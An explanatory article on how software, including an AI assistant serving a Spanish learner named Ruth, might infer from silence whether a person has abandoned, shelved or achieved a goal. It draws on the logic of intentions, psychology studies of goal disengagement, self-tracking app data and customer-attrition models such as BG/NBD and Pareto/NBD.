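# Inferring from behavior and inactivity that a person has given up a goal

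## What does it mean to give up a goal without saying so?

People often stop wanting something they once asked software to help with, and often they do not say so. A recommender system, which chooses films, products or lessons based on a user's past behavior, may then keep serving an interest the user no longer has. An AI assistant acting for someone may keep booking and paying for things that person no longer wants. Software may also wrongly conclude that someone has given up a goal, because people fall silent about things they still want. Psychologists study how people let go of goals, and statisticians estimate from purchase records which customers have left for good. In plan recognition, a branch of AI, programs infer people's aims from their actions. The most exact definitions of dropping a goal come from the logic of artificial agents.

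For example, in January a woman named Ruth asks an AI assistant to book a conversation partner every Tuesday evening so that she can practice Spanish, and to keep her subscription to an online Spanish course running. For four months she talks to the partners and works through the lessons. In May she stops doing both and sends the assistant no message about Spanish. The assistant still books a partner every Tuesday and renews the course every month.

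At least five different states of affairs would produce this silence, and they call for different behavior from the assistant.

| State of the goal | What has happened | What the assistant ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Active, between two actions | Ruth is spending three weeks in Mexico, where she speaks Spanish all day | Keep both arrangements, and skip the Tuesdays she will miss |
| Dormant | She still wants to learn, but work takes up her evenings until the autumn | Pause the bookings, pause the course if restarting it is cheap, and keep the goal on record |
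| Forgotten | Spanish has slipped her mind, and she has decided nothing | Remind her once and act on her answer |
| Achieved by other means | She shares an apartment with a Colombian friend and now speaks as well as she ever hoped to | End both arrangements and record the goal as reached |
| Abandoned | She has decided that she no longer wants to learn Spanish | End both arrangements and stop suggesting Spanish material |

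Someone who already knows the state can easily fill in the right-hand column. The assistant has only the missed calls and the unopened lessons, which are the same in every row. Mistaking an achieved goal for an abandoned one matters less than some other confusions, because the assistant still cancels the right things. It goes wrong only later, when it withholds Spanish novels from a woman who can now read them.

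### Terms, and two ways to be wrong

A *goal* here is an outcome that a person is committed to bringing about, rather than a passing wish. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, similarly distinguish desires from intentions. A man may desire to marry Ann and also desire to marry Beth, and he may desire things he believes impossible. Intentions have to be consistent, and they persist until the person has grounds to drop them. If Ruth had only watched a Spanish film in January and thought it would be nice to follow the dialogue, she would have had a desire. She set aside her Tuesdays and paid for a course, which is better evidence of a goal.

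A *standing instruction* is a request that a system keeps carrying out until someone tells it otherwise. Ruth gave two, both serving the same goal. An instruction can remain in force after she gives up the goal, or become pointless while she still has it. If she had found a tutor herself in May, for example, she would no longer have needed the Tuesday bookings, but her goal would have been as active as before.

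*Tacit abandonment* means giving up a goal without telling the system that serves the goal. A *dormant goal* is one that a person still holds but is not acting on, whether she set it aside on purpose or work on it simply stopped. *False abandonment* is the error of treating a goal that someone still holds as one she has given up. If the assistant makes this error about Ruth, it cancels everything while she is in Mexico, and she comes home to find that her regular partner has taken another student. *False persistence* is the error of treating a goal she has given up as one she still holds, so that payments continue for a language she no longer wants to learn.

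An assistant can avoid both of these errors about the goal and still do the wrong thing. If it pays for a partner every Tuesday while Ruth's goal is dormant, it wastes her money, even though it is right that she wants to learn Spanish.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Logicians who design artificial agents had to say exactly when such an agent may stop pursuing something. An agent that drops its goals too easily finishes nothing, and one that never drops them keeps working at tasks that are done or hopeless. The standard account comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who set out to make explicit "the conditions under which an agent can drop his goals". Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out its formal definition, which a few letters make shorter. For an outcome p, let W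 stand for "the agent wants p to come true later", F for "the agent believes that p is false now", T for "the agent believes that p is true" and N for "the agent believes that p will never be true". The agent has a persistent goal that p when three things hold together:

W ∧ F ∧ BEFORE(T ∨ N, ¬W)

Let p be "Ruth speaks Spanish". The first two clauses are that she wants to speak it one day and believes she does not speak it yet. In the last clause, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever happens, A happens first. So if Ruth ever stops wanting to speak Spanish, she must first have come to believe either that she speaks it or that she never will.

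Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, describe an agent of this sort as fanatically committed. They attach to the goal a condition q, a reason the agent may have for keeping it, and also let the agent drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. If Ruth was learning Spanish because she planned to move to Valencia, and the move falls through, she may stop, even though she thinks she could still learn the language. Herzig and Lorini justify adding q on the grounds that the version without it is too strong, since people reasonably drop a goal once they have reached the larger goal that gave rise to it.

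Under the strict definition, if Ruth quits out of boredom while still believing that she can learn Spanish, she never had a persistent goal. The BEFORE clause covers her whole future, so whether she was committed in January depends partly on how she stops in May. Creel points out that an agent may misapprehend its own commitments for this reason. If q is allowed to be "I enjoy the lessons", however, Ruth was committed and then dropped the goal as the definition allows. Herzig and Lorini describe q as an unspecified side condition. Leaving it open makes the definition fit human beings better, but an assistant can then rule out much less with it, since it will rarely know every reason Ruth had.

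Each of the exits is a change of belief, and Ruth can change her beliefs without touching her phone, so an observer may see no sign that she has given up the goal. Nor does holding a persistent goal oblige her to do anything in a given week. Munindar Singh made this point as a criticism of the theory. In his example, which Creel quotes, a man can have the persistent goal that the German politician Helmut Kohl stand on top of Mount Everest, and keep it forever, without doing anything about it. Singh was criticizing a theorem that would imply Kohl eventually gets there, but his example also shows that holding a goal is logically compatible with complete silence. Cohen and Levesque do assume that no agent goes on forever trying to achieve the same thing, but they set no deadline.

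It would be unfair to blame the theory for failing as a detector. Creel reads it as a specification for building artificial agents rather than a logic for reasoning about other agents' minds, although Cohen and Levesque also claim that their principles approximate a theory of human action. The theory is most useful to Ruth's assistant as a statement of what the assistant would have to find out, which is whether Ruth now believes that she has succeeded, that she cannot succeed, or that her reason for pursuing the goal is gone.

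### Inactive goals and dropped goals

The concept of a persistent goal has no obvious place for dormancy. Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent's goals are always consistent with one another, and suggest in a footnote that a better theory would rank goals and let the agent drop one that conflicts with a higher-ranked goal. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, build a ranked theory, but they keep the lower-ranked goal in a conflict on the list and mark it inactive.

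Their agent has a list of prioritized goals, which may contradict one another. She uses the list to compute her chosen goals, the ones she is currently committed to. She starts with every future she considers possible, then works down the list, keeping only the futures in which the next goal also comes true. If that would leave no futures, she skips the goal and leaves it inactive. She repeats the computation whenever something happens. In their running example, an agent wants, in descending order, to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, and she knows that the PhD is incompatible with both of the others. She therefore pursues wealth and happiness. Then she goes bankrupt, which makes wealth impossible, and the PhD becomes active. Happiness becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD, although she never dropped it as a goal and it is neither achieved nor impossible.

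Dropping a goal in this logic, by contrast, is an action that the agent performs at a particular step. It replaces the goal on her list with a trivial condition that is satisfied anyway, so a later change in the world can't bring the goal back.

Suppose that in May Ruth signs up for a December accountancy exam that will take up every evening until then, and that she ranks it above her goal of holding a conversation in Spanish by Christmas. No future she considers possible includes both, so the Spanish goal becomes inactive. In August the examining body withdraws the exam. Her top goal is now impossible, so she recomputes which goals to pursue, and Spanish becomes active again if four months are still enough. Now suppose a second Ruth signed up for the same exam but dropped Spanish for good that evening. From May to August the assistant's logs for the two women are identical, with no calls,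 lessons or messages. The women differ in what each would do if the exam were withdrawn, and the logs can't show that difference until it is withdrawn in August.

Even in August, the evidence is clear only for the agent in the logic. Khan and Lespérance describe her as idealized because she reconsiders everything at every step and always pursues the best consistent set of goals. A real Ruth with free evenings may spend September sleeping, or may not think of Spanish until a friend mentions it. The agent in the model can't forget a goal, which stays on her list until she explicitly drops it. If Ruth doesn't return to Spanish once the obstacle is gone, it is more likely that she has abandoned it, but estimating how much more likely requires evidence about people, which the logic doesn't provide.

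### Why the assistant never hears of it

Khan and Lespérance hold that when an agent drops a goal, she should also drop the subgoals and plans she adopted for its sake. They suggest recording each subgoal jointly with its parent, so that dropping the parent removes both. The weekly call and the course are subgoals of this kind, but Ruth handed them to an assistant while the parent goal stayed in her head. When she drops that goal, there is no link to remove the bookings too.

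*Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005) also gives a formal model of the assistant's side of the arrangement. An agent adopts a requested goal unless it already has a conflicting one, and keeps it until the requester explicitly cancels the request. The paper proves that the goal persists through any action other than a cancellation, as long as the agent knows that the action doesn't affect the goal's content. Silence therefore never ends a request in this model. This is correct as a literal reading of Ruth's request, but it guarantees false persistence whenever she abandons the goal tacitly, because the model includes her request but not her reason for making it.

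One remedy would be an obligation to speak up, and Levesque and colleagues derive one for teams. In their example, two cars drive in convoy, with A leading until B knows his own way home. If each driver merely intends to do his own part, the arrangement can fail even when both mean well. B may have to pull over with engine trouble, and A, wrongly concluding from the stop that B now knows the road, may drive on without him. A joint commitment protects against this. Under their definition, a team member who privately finds that the goal has been achieved or is impossible becomes committed to making this known to the other, and A goes on assuming that B is following until he gets such a signal.

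An assistant that books partners indefinitely behaves like A in the well-run convoy. This would be right if Ruth had made the matching commitment to signal, but few people think a subscription commits them to that, and her January request didn't oblige her to report a change of heart. Without that commitment, the assistant has to guess whether she has given up, like the two separate drivers guessing what a car by the side of the road means.

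### Drift, and the moment of dropping

So far we have treated abandonment as an event, with the goal on Ruth's list at one step and off it at the next. Much of the behavior a recommender records changes more gradually. *Preference drift* is change in what a person wants over time, and statisticians call such preferences non-stationary. Imagine that Ruth had joined four calls in February, three in March, two in April and one in May, because she liked them slightly less each month. She would not have given anything up on any particular evening. The decline alone would not show that her commitment had weakened either, since she might have tired of talking to strangers and taken to Spanish podcasts, in which case only her taste in methods would have drifted.

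Whether the activity stops gradually or suddenly does not reliably distinguish the two, because a gradual shift in priorities can end in a sudden stop. When Khan and Lespérance's agent adopts a new goal at some level of her priority list, every goal at that level or below moves down one place. Ruth might take on a new job, the care of her father and a seat in a choir, and Spanish would slide from first place to fourth but remain active as long as some possible future had room for all four. If one more commitment above Spanish then leaves no room for it, Spanish becomes inactive in a single step, and her attendance falls from every week to never, although she has decided nothing about Spanish.

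If Ruth's interest in Spanish has drifted, the assistant should scale back, for example to a partner every other week or a cheaper plan, but if she has abandoned the goal, it should end both arrangements. A system that tracks only a falling score for her interest needs a cutoff below which it treats the interest as gone. Its designers choose that cutoff, and it may not correspond to any event in Ruth's life.

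## What do people do when they stop working on a goal, and how often do they return?

People give up goals more slowly and in a less orderly way than the agent in Khan and Lespérance's logic, which drops a goal in a single step and can never forget one. Psychologists usually define *disengagement* from a goal as withdrawing both effort and commitment, following 2003 work by Wrosch and colleagues. Ruth's assistant can see some of her effort, in the calls she joins and the lessons she opens, but it can't see her commitment.

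Kappes and Schattke (2022), reviewing this research in *You have to let go sometimes*, divide disengagement into what a person does, how she feels about the goal and how much she thinks about it. These may change at different times. Ruth might stop joining calls in May, stop caring about Spanish in July, and still catch herself rehearsing verbs in September. Many experiments record only behavior, such as how long people keep working at a task that has no solution. Kappes and Schattke accept that a drop in effort may be a sign of disengagement, but warn that the person may still be committed and only pausing. They also discuss motivation intensity theory, which holds that people put in more effort as a task gets harder, as long as success is possible and worth the effort. A learner who finds Spanish easier in May than in January could therefore work less at it and want it just as much.

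### Letting go can take months

Before giving up an important goal, people often spend weeks or months torn between trying harder and letting go, a state psychologists call an *action crisis*. In *Choosing to lose it*, Holding, Moore and colleagues (2022) proposed that a similar state, an *inaction crisis*, can follow the decision, when someone has begun to let go but has doubts and thinks about starting again. They give the example of someone who still spends hours looking at an ex-partner's social media profile after a breakup. They take from Klinger's work of the 1970s the idea that disengagement unfolds over time, so deciding to give up a goal is separate from having given it up.

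To follow the process, they asked 510 students one September to name a personal goal that they were giving up or wanted to start giving up. Nearly all of them named one, though the question encouraged them to. On average, the students rated the go, when it still mattered to them, at 5.4 out of 7 for importance and had already been letting go of it for eight months, in a few cases for years. The researchers surveyed them again in December, March and May. On statements such as "I feel torn about letting go of this goal", the average answer was 4.0 out of 7 in December and 3.7 in March. The students' sense of progress in letting go averaged 4.7 in December and 4.8 in March and May. By May, the average student had been letting go for about sixteen months and still had not finished.

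Students who had decided for themselves to give up a goal, for instance because it no longer fitted their values, wavered less and had got further in letting go by May. Those who felt forced to give it up by other people or their own embarrassment tended to waver more. These associations were modest and based on self-reports. Holding and colleagues measured the wish to return to the goal but did not count how many students went back to it.

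If Ruth is in an inaction crisis in June, the assistant may not be able to rely even on a sincere answer from her. She might tell it to cancel the course, mean it, and ask for the course back two weeks later. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal treats the agent as either still wanting the outcome or having stopped wanting it. Many of these students would have had trouble saying which was true of them.

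### Shelved and frozen goals

A *shelved goal* is one that a person has deliberately set aside and intends to return to. Kappes and Schattke discuss an experiment with 214 adults that compared shelving a goal with giving it up for good. Each participant could collect points toward two prizes, worth about 100 euros each, by reading cards on health psychology for one prize or social psychology for the other and then answering quiz questions. Time was limited, so working toward one prize left less time for the other. After six rounds, the experimenters told 104 randomly chosen participants to give up one goal permanently and the other 110 to shelve one. Six rounds later, the people who had shelved a goal could choose whether to return to it.

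People who shelved a goal and people who gave one up for good felt about equally relieved of the conflict between their goals once they had only one to work on. Those who shelved a goal felt less regret. They also came to value the goal less during the break, but the drop was smaller than among people who had given one up for good. When the choice came, 61 of the 110 people who had shelved a goal went back to it and the other 49 let it go. Those 49 had preferred the other prize more strongly from the start and had lost more interest in the shelved goal during the break.

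The session lasted about fifty minutes and the experimenters imposed the shelving, so the 55% figure doesn't estimate how many people return to a language. Still, the middle six rounds resemble Ruth's summer on a small scale, because both groups had been told to leave one goal alone and an observer would have seen the same behavior from both. Participants never returned to nearly half of the shelved goals, and nothing they had done in the meantime marked the change from shelving a goal to giving it up. Since shelving brought as much relief as giving up, and less regret, a busy person may have little to gain from making a final decision, let alone announcing one.

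A *frozen goal* is one that a person remains committed to although work on it has stalled. Davydenko and colleagues, who coined the term in 2019, found that 92% of the people they asked had at least one. In May 2021, Hubley and Scholer (2022, *Melting COVID-frozen goals*) asked Americans what percentage of their current personal goals the pandemic had frozen, and defined these as goals they had not given up but were taking no concrete steps toward. The average answer was 28%, or about 25% if we include the 19 people who answered zero, whom Hubley and Scholer excluded from the analysis.

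The 226 remaining participants also described one frozen goal and one active goal and rated both on seven-point scales. Effort averaged 3.7 for the frozen goals and 5.8 for the active ones, while commitment averaged 5.4 and 6.2. Because effort differed much more than commitment, an observer who inferred commitment to the frozen goals from effort would have underestimated it. Hobbies and leisure, including travel, made up 32% of the frozen goals but only 6% of the active ones. A travel site that interpreted its customers' silence that spring as a loss of interest would probably have been wrong about many of them.

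Hubley and Scholer were mainly interested in distress. People who could not stop thinking about a frozen goal reported more stress, anxiety and depressive symptoms, but commitment to the goal was not by itself linked to these. In an exploratory analysis, however, greater commitment was associated with more depressive symptoms when people thought they were unlikely ever to reach the goal. A single survey can't show what causes what. If the pattern is real, though, people can hold on to most stalled goals with little distress, which would help explain why they leave so many unresolved.

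### How many come back

None of these studies followed people long enough to count returns in daily life. The best evidence on such returns comes from *I'll Be Back* (Lin, Althoff and Leskovec, 2018), which analyzed records from Argus, a phone app in which people log their exercise, weight, sleep, food and drink. The records run from July 2013 to January 2016 and include 115 million entries by 1.3 million people who had used the app for at least a week. The study excluded steps the phone counted automatically, so every entry is something a user chose to record.

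A break meant more than 30 days without an entry. 76% of users took a break and came back, and 59% did so at least twice. When the threshold was raised to 90 days, 58% still came back. If these rates applied to Ruth, the assistant should expect her to return.

The return rates that Lin and colleagues report don't apply to someone who stops logging after a few weeks, because they included only users whose first and last entries were more than 30 days apart. They reasoned that nobody else could have shown a 30-day break and a return. The rule is reasonable for measuring how often long-term users take breaks, but it also removes many of the people who left for good. Suppose two users each log their weight for three weeks in March. One never opens the app again, so her entries span only three weeks and she is excluded. The other comes back in July, so his entries span four months and he counts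 as a returner. Nobody could have told them apart in April, so an assistant watching them then would need the return rate for both kinds of user together.

Lin and colleagues don't report that rate, but their other figures put a ceiling on it. The average user had 1.7 active periods, which comes to 0.7 returns per user. Let s be the share of all users who pass the 30-day rule. Everyone who ever returned passes it. Of those who pass, 76% returned at least once and 59% at least twice, so the returns per user come to at least s × (0.76 + 0.59). Therefore:

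s × (0.76 + 0.59) ≤ 0.7, so s ≤ 0.52, and 0.76 × s ≤ 0.39

So at most about 39% of all users took a break and came back within the 31 months. Because the 1.7 is rounded, this maximum could be as high as 42%, and some people will have returned after the records ended.

A second set of numbers in the paper gives a lower estimate. For a prediction exercise, Lin and colleagues selected 851,582 users who had made no entry in the last 180 days of the records. These users had 1,267,897 active periods in total. Each user has exactly one last period, so about a third of the periods were followed by another. This estimate is biased low because the selection excludes everyone who used the app in the final six months. Even so, a figure between a third and two fifths is a much better starting point for an assistant than three quarters, and it means a return is less likely than not.

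The first break lasted 114 days on average, and later ones were shorter. This average includes only people who returned, so an assistant can't use it to estimate how likely someone still absent on day 115 is to come back. That estimate requires the statistical models of silence.

It was also hard to predict who would return. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict, at the end of an active period, whether the user would ever be back. Its inputs were the length and pattern of use, the user's main activity, changes in weight and fitness, age, gender and joining date. Given one user who returned after a first period and one who didn't, the model would rank the returner higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of that success may have little to do with psychology, because the joining date was among the most useful inputs, and someone who joined in 2013 had more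 months in which to come back than someone who joined in 2015.

Return rates also varied with what people used the app for. Among users with at least ten entries in a period, those who mainly logged their heart rate were the most likely to return, at 52%, although their active periods lasted less than nine weeks. Runners and people who logged their sleep kept going for more than fourteen weeks but were less likely to come back. Long, steady use before a gap is therefore not a reliable sign that the person will resume.

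### Back to the app, but to the same goal?

People who returned to the Argus app after a break had made fewer entries, and fewer kinds of entry, in their last week before the break than in the first week of that period of use. In their first week back, both numbers jumped to roughly that earlier first-week level. This suggests that they were starting again, because people continuing a weakened habit would probably return at the low level at which they had stopped.

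Lin and colleagues describe users as having several "lives", or periods of activity, which they explain by users' goals. For example, someone joins to lose weight, loses some, and leaves because the app has served its purpose. Months later she has regained the weight or has a new aim, so she starts again. Average weights fit this explanation, since they were lower at the end of each active period than at the start, and higher again when people came back. Runs and walks got longer during each period and were shorter when people returned.

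The burst of activity is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because people returning to an old goal with fresh enthusiasm would show it too. What people logged is better evidence. After the first break, 49% had the same main activity as before, rising to 67% after the fifth. Lin and colleagues conclude that people typically return with the same intent, and compare these figures with the 11% match rate expected from picking one of nine activities at random. That baseline is too low, because about a third of users mainly logged drinks and a fifth mainly logged their heart rate, so two unrelated users would match about 15% of the time on those activities alone. People return to their previous main activity much more often than chance would predict, but after a first break about half mainly logged something else.

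People can change their main activity while keeping the same goal. Users who mainly logged walks lost 5.2 kilograms on average, and those who mainly logged runs lost 3.9, so some people who moved from weighing themselves to walking may have been trying to lose weight the whole time. Conversely, a man who logs his weight again after a year may have reached his first target long ago and be working toward a second.

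Suppose Ruth reopens her Spanish course in September and does four lessons in one evening. She may be taking up her old goal, but she may also be helping a nephew with his homework or learning to write a polite email to a client in Madrid. If the assistant responds by booking conversation partners every Tuesday again, it assumes she has returned for the same reason she started in January. Whether a return can ever prove that someone held the goal all along is a separate question.

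### What people say after they have stopped

App records don't show why people stop, so researchers have also asked them. In *Reconsidering the Device in the Drawer*, Epstein, Kang and colleagues surveyed 141 people who owned a Fitbit, a wearable step counter, and had stopped using it. Participants shared their step records with the researchers, so their behavior can be compared with how they felt.

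Of the 141 people, 64 (45%) had already lapsed and restarted at least once. Fifty had used the device in three or more stretches at least 30 days apart, and the other fourteen had used it in two. The 45% is close to the upper bound for Argus, but the comparison is loose because everyone in this sample was in the middle of a lapse.

About 108 of the 141 participants, or 77%, said they would use a Fitbit again, when their devices had recorded no data for around eight months on average. Of the 70 who felt guilty about stopping or frustrated that the device had not changed their habits, 97% said they would use one again. So did 76% of the 45 who had mixed feelings and 24% of the 21 who had found the device useless or unpleasant. The other five felt that they had learned what they needed to know about their habits, and one of them said they would use a Fitbit again. These were only stated intentions,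 and nobody checked later whether the participants followed through.

The researchers found only a loose connection between how people had used their devices and how they felt about tracking, though they had expected a close one. This makes attitudes hard to infer from a log. Knowing how long ago someone stopped didn't help much either, since the 24 people who had stopped within the past month resembled the 117 who had stopped earlier, both in how they had used the device and in how they felt about it. About half of the guilty or frustrated group had stopped because they lost the device or didn't replace it when it broke. The log looks the same for a man who found he didn't miss his broken Fitbit and a participant who had loved hers, lost it and couldn't afford a new one.

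The researchers also had to exclude 13 people, about one in twelve of those who had stopped using their Fitbit, because they turned out to have switched to another brand of tracker. Their inactivity on Fitbit did not mean they had given up tracking.

In *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps*, another survey study, Epstein, Caraway and colleagues (2016) examined whether people stop because of the goal or the tool. They surveyed 193 people who had once tracked their physical activity, finances or location, and interviewed 12. They identified six main reasons for stopping. The shares below come from a questionnaire completed by 68 people who had tracked activity, 56 who had tracked finances and 42 who had tracked location.

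| Reason for stopping | Activity | Finances | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the data was too much work | 45.6% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Unease about having or sharing the data | 2.9% | 1.8% | 45.2% |
| Discomfort at what the data revealed | 5.9% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Doubts about the quality of the data | 5.9% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Had learned enough | 11.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| A change in life circumstances | 13.2% | 10.7% | 2.4% |

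In every column, the most common reason concerns the tracking itself. Someone who is tired of typing her expenses into a spreadsheet may want to save money as much as ever. The other reasons are harder to interpret. A change in circumstances could end the goal, as when a participant gave up running for other kinds of exercise, or only block it, as when a cyclist was badly injured. Some people stopped tracking their finances because they had lost their jobs and had no money to track, and others because they were out of debt and earning well, but a budgeting app would record the same inactivity for both groups.

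Some people stopped because they forgot. One participant stopped tracking his location because it slipped his mind, and he had no feelings about it either way. An interviewee had not thought about her running app until the survey reminded her that she had once used it. Forgetting doesn't imply indifference, though. In the Fitbit survey, one person who wanted to give the device another chance said he kept forgetting about it. He would welcome a reminder, which would be pointless for the man who had stopped tracking his location.

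### Stopping because it worked

People may also become inactive because they have succeeded. Researchers who study web search use the term *good abandonment* for when a user leaves a page of results without clicking because the page has already answered the question. Similar cases occur in self-tracking. Epstein and colleagues describe earlier interviews with people who had stopped using Wii Fit, an exercise video game, because they had taken up other forms of exercise. These people regarded stopping as a success. Other researchers have since called such cases "happy abandonment" and urged designers to support them.

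It is unclear how often people stop because they have got what they wanted. Lin and colleagues make this central to their account of Argus, since its users tended to leave after losing weight or lengthening their runs. But nobody had asked those users what their targets were, and improvement poorly predicted who would return. A model based on changes in performance and the number of entries for each activity distinguished those who returned from those who didn't at most 58% of the time. The surveys suggest that only a minority leave satisfied. In the table above, 12% of people who tracked their activity and 14% of those who tracked their finances had learned enough, as had five of the 141 lapsed Fitbit users.

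People who stop tracking because they have learned enough may still be pursuing their goal. Among those who stopped for this reason, all of the finance trackers and about three quarters of the activity trackers were still using what tracking had taught them. One woman compared her budgeting software to training wheels and said she now followed her budget carefully without it. Another participant had started tracking because he wanted to run five kilometers without stopping. He stopped tracking after he reached that distance, but he was still running it whenever he could when Epstein and colleagues surveyed him.

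## How long must a silence last before it counts as evidence?

Online shops have the same problem as Ruth's assistant. A gym knows when a member leaves because she has to cancel, but a customer can stop buying CDs from a website without telling anyone. Marketing researchers call this *latent attrition*, meaning dropout that nobody observes and a company has to infer from a record of activity. In 1987 Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo published a model of it, the Pareto/NBD, whose mathematics works just as well for Spanish lessons. Other researchers have been adapting the model ever since.

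These models compare a silence with the person's usual pace. A learner who takes one lesson a month may easily go three weeks without one, but a weekly learner rarely does unless something has changed.

### From a usual pace to a probability

The simplest version of the calculation comes from the BG/NBD model. *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way* (Fader, Hardie and Lee, 2003) introduces this model as a substitute for the Pareto/NBD that anyone could run in a spreadsheet. It assumes that an active person acts at random moments, at an average rate r, so the chance that she does nothing for a period s is e^(−rs), where e is about 2.718. It also assumes that after each action she has a probability p of dropping out for good.

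Imagine 1,000 learners who have each just taken a lesson. They take one lesson a week on average, and p is 0.1. A hundred of them drop out straight away and take no more lessons. Of the 900 who are still active, about 5% (e^(−3)) will happen to take no lesson in the next three weeks, which makes 45 people. After three weeks, the silent group therefore consists of 100 dropouts and 45 active learners, so each of them has a 45 in 145 chance of still being active, or 31%. In general:

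chance of still being active = (1 − p)e^(−rs) / [p + (1 − p)e^(−rs)]

If learners take only one lesson every four weeks on average, 47% of the active ones will be silent for three weeks by chance, and the share of silent learners who are still active rises to 81%.

So it makes sense to measure a silence in multiples of the person's usual gap. With p at 0.1, the chance that a learner is still active falls to one half after about 2.2 usual gaps, which is just over two weeks for the weekly learner and nearly nine weeks for the other learner. Silence is weaker evidence when dropping out is less likely. If only one learner in fifty dropped out after each lesson, a weekly learner who had been silent for three weeks would still have a 71% chance of being active.

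### Why three numbers are enough

Ruth's assistant doesn't know her r and p, so it has to estimate them from her record. Under the BG/NBD it needs only three facts: how many times she has acted (x), when she last acted (t), and how long the record runs (T).

The reason becomes clear when we write down how probable a whole record is. If Ruth's first action comes at time t₁, it contributes a factor of r·e^(−r·t₁). For the second action she must have stayed after the first and then waited from t₁ to t₂, which contributes (1 − p)·r·e^(−r(t₂ − t₁)). Every later action adds a factor of the same form. When we multiply the factors, the waiting times in the exponents add up to t, and all the dates in between cancel:

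(1 − p)^(x−1) · r^x · e^(−rt) · [p + (1 − p)e^(−r(T − t))]

The term in square brackets is the probability that she is silent at the end, either because she dropped out after her last action or because she stayed and happened to do nothing.

Suppose one learner spaces ten lessons evenly over twenty weeks, and another takes nine in the first two weeks and the tenth in week twenty. The assistant would give both the same chance of still being active. It assumes that actions fall at random, so the expected remaining wait is the same however long someone has already waited. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (2026) explains that the Pareto/NBD is also "memoryless" in this way. This is convenient for a company with millions of customers, but it ignores how regularly each person tends to act.

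Three numbers about one person give little information, so the models also use everyone else's records. They assume that people's rates of action follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. The BG/NBD also assumes that dropout probabilities follow a beta distribution, a similar family for numbers between 0 and 1. It treats the two as independent, so how often someone buys doesn't help predict her chance of leaving after any one purchase. The assistant would estimate these curves from all its users and then adjust them for Ruth.

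Fader and colleagues did this with 2,357 people who first bought from CDNOW, an online music shop, in early 1997. Their estimates imply that a customer who made two more purchases and then none for eight weeks had a 73% chance of still being active. The chance was 64% for a customer who made seven more purchases and then none for nine weeks. Her chance was lower, even though she had bought more often, because a nine-week gap was much more unusual for her. A third customer, who made one more purchase in her second week and then none for 37 weeks, had a 21% chance.

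### Dropping out at any moment

In the older Pareto/NBD model, people can drop out at any time, not only after an action. Fader and Hardie (2005) list its assumptions in *A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions*. A customer is "alive" for a while and then permanently inactive. While alive, she buys at random moments at a rate r, as in the BG/NBD, and has a constant dropout rate, m. Both rates follow gamma distributions across customers and are independent of each other. For the whole customer base, these assumptions imply a Pareto distribution of lifetimes and a negative binomial distribution (NBD) of purchases, which give the model its name.

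For a customer with known rates, the chance of still being alive after a silence s is:

1 / [1 + (m / (r + m)) · (e^((r + m)s) − 1)]

Suppose m is 0.1 a week. After three weeks' silence, the Pareto/NBD gives a weekly learner a 30% chance of still being active, almost the same as the BG/NBD. But it gives someone who takes a lesson every four weeks a 65% chance, compared with 81% under the BG/NBD. Her chance is lower under the Pareto/NBD because she runs a one in ten risk of dropping out every week, rather than once every four weeks.

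Which assumption suits Ruth depends on why people like her stop. If a dull or embarrassing conversation puts her off, she will tend to drop out right after a call. If her job gets busier, she could drop out on any day. The people in Epstein and colleagues' surveys had stopped for both kinds of reason.

The BG/NBD assumption also makes frequent users leave sooner, since each action is another chance to drop out. Ghosh and Schein (2026), in *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models*, object that this is often untrue of real customers. More strangely, the assumption implies that a customer who has made no repeat purchase can't have dropped out. At CDNOW, 1,411 of the 2,357 customers made no repeat purchase in the first 39 weeks, and under the BG/NBD all of them were certainly still active.

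These 1,411 customers made 334 purchases between them over the next 39 weeks, so at least 1,077 of them bought nothing more in that time. Under the BG/NBD model, all 1,411 were still customers at the start of those weeks, which is hard to believe. Yet its forecast was better than the Pareto/NBD model's. The BG/NBD predicted 0.23 purchases per customer and the Pareto/NBD predicted 0.14, while the actual figure was 0.24.

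The 334 purchases made up 18% of everything the sample bought in those weeks. A shop that had assumed all its silent customers were gone would have been right about at least three quarters of them but would have lost nearly a fifth of its repeat orders.

### Adding people who will be back

Both models treat dropout as permanent. If a customer returns after a year, the models count her as having been active all along, with one very long gap. Treating dropout as permanent makes little sense for Ruth, who may put Spanish aside until the autumn. Her assistant needs a third possibility, a dormant goal, with a *return rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that an inactive person resumes.

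Take another 1,000 weekly learners who have just had a lesson, with invented numbers. Of these, 700 are still active, 200 still want to learn but have stopped for now, and 100 have given up. The dormant learners return at a rate of 0.05 a week, so about one in twenty of those still away comes back each week. After s weeks of silence, the chance that a learner has abandoned the goal is:

0.1 / [0.7e^(−s) + 0.2e^(−0.05s) + 0.1]

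| Weeks of silence | Active | Dormant | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| 8 | under 1% | 57% | 43% |
| 14 | under 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 26 | under 1% | 35% | 65% |
| 52 | under 1% | 13% | 87% |

After three weeks, only 35 of the 700 active learners are still silent, and after eight weeks most likely none are. From then on, the assistant has to distinguish dormant learners from those who have given up, and the only difference is that some dormant learners come back. Half of the remaining dormant learners return every 14 weeks, so the odds that a silent learner has given up rather than gone dormant double over the same period.

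If people who still held the goal returned to it at a rate of 0.01 a week, the chance of abandonment after a full year of silence would be only 46%. If they never returned, the chance would stay at its starting value of 33% however long the assistant waited. For frozen goals like those that Hubley and Scholer studied, a year of silence may therefore be almost no evidence of abandonment.

The starting numbers also matter. Assuming twice as many dormant learners as quitters is probably optimistic, since people who stopped using the Argus app were more likely to stay away than to return. If we swap the two figures, the chance of abandonment is 62% after three weeks, 88% after 26 and 96% after 52. Over the first few weeks, an assistant's estimate depends more on its assumptions about people in general than on what it has seen Ruth do.

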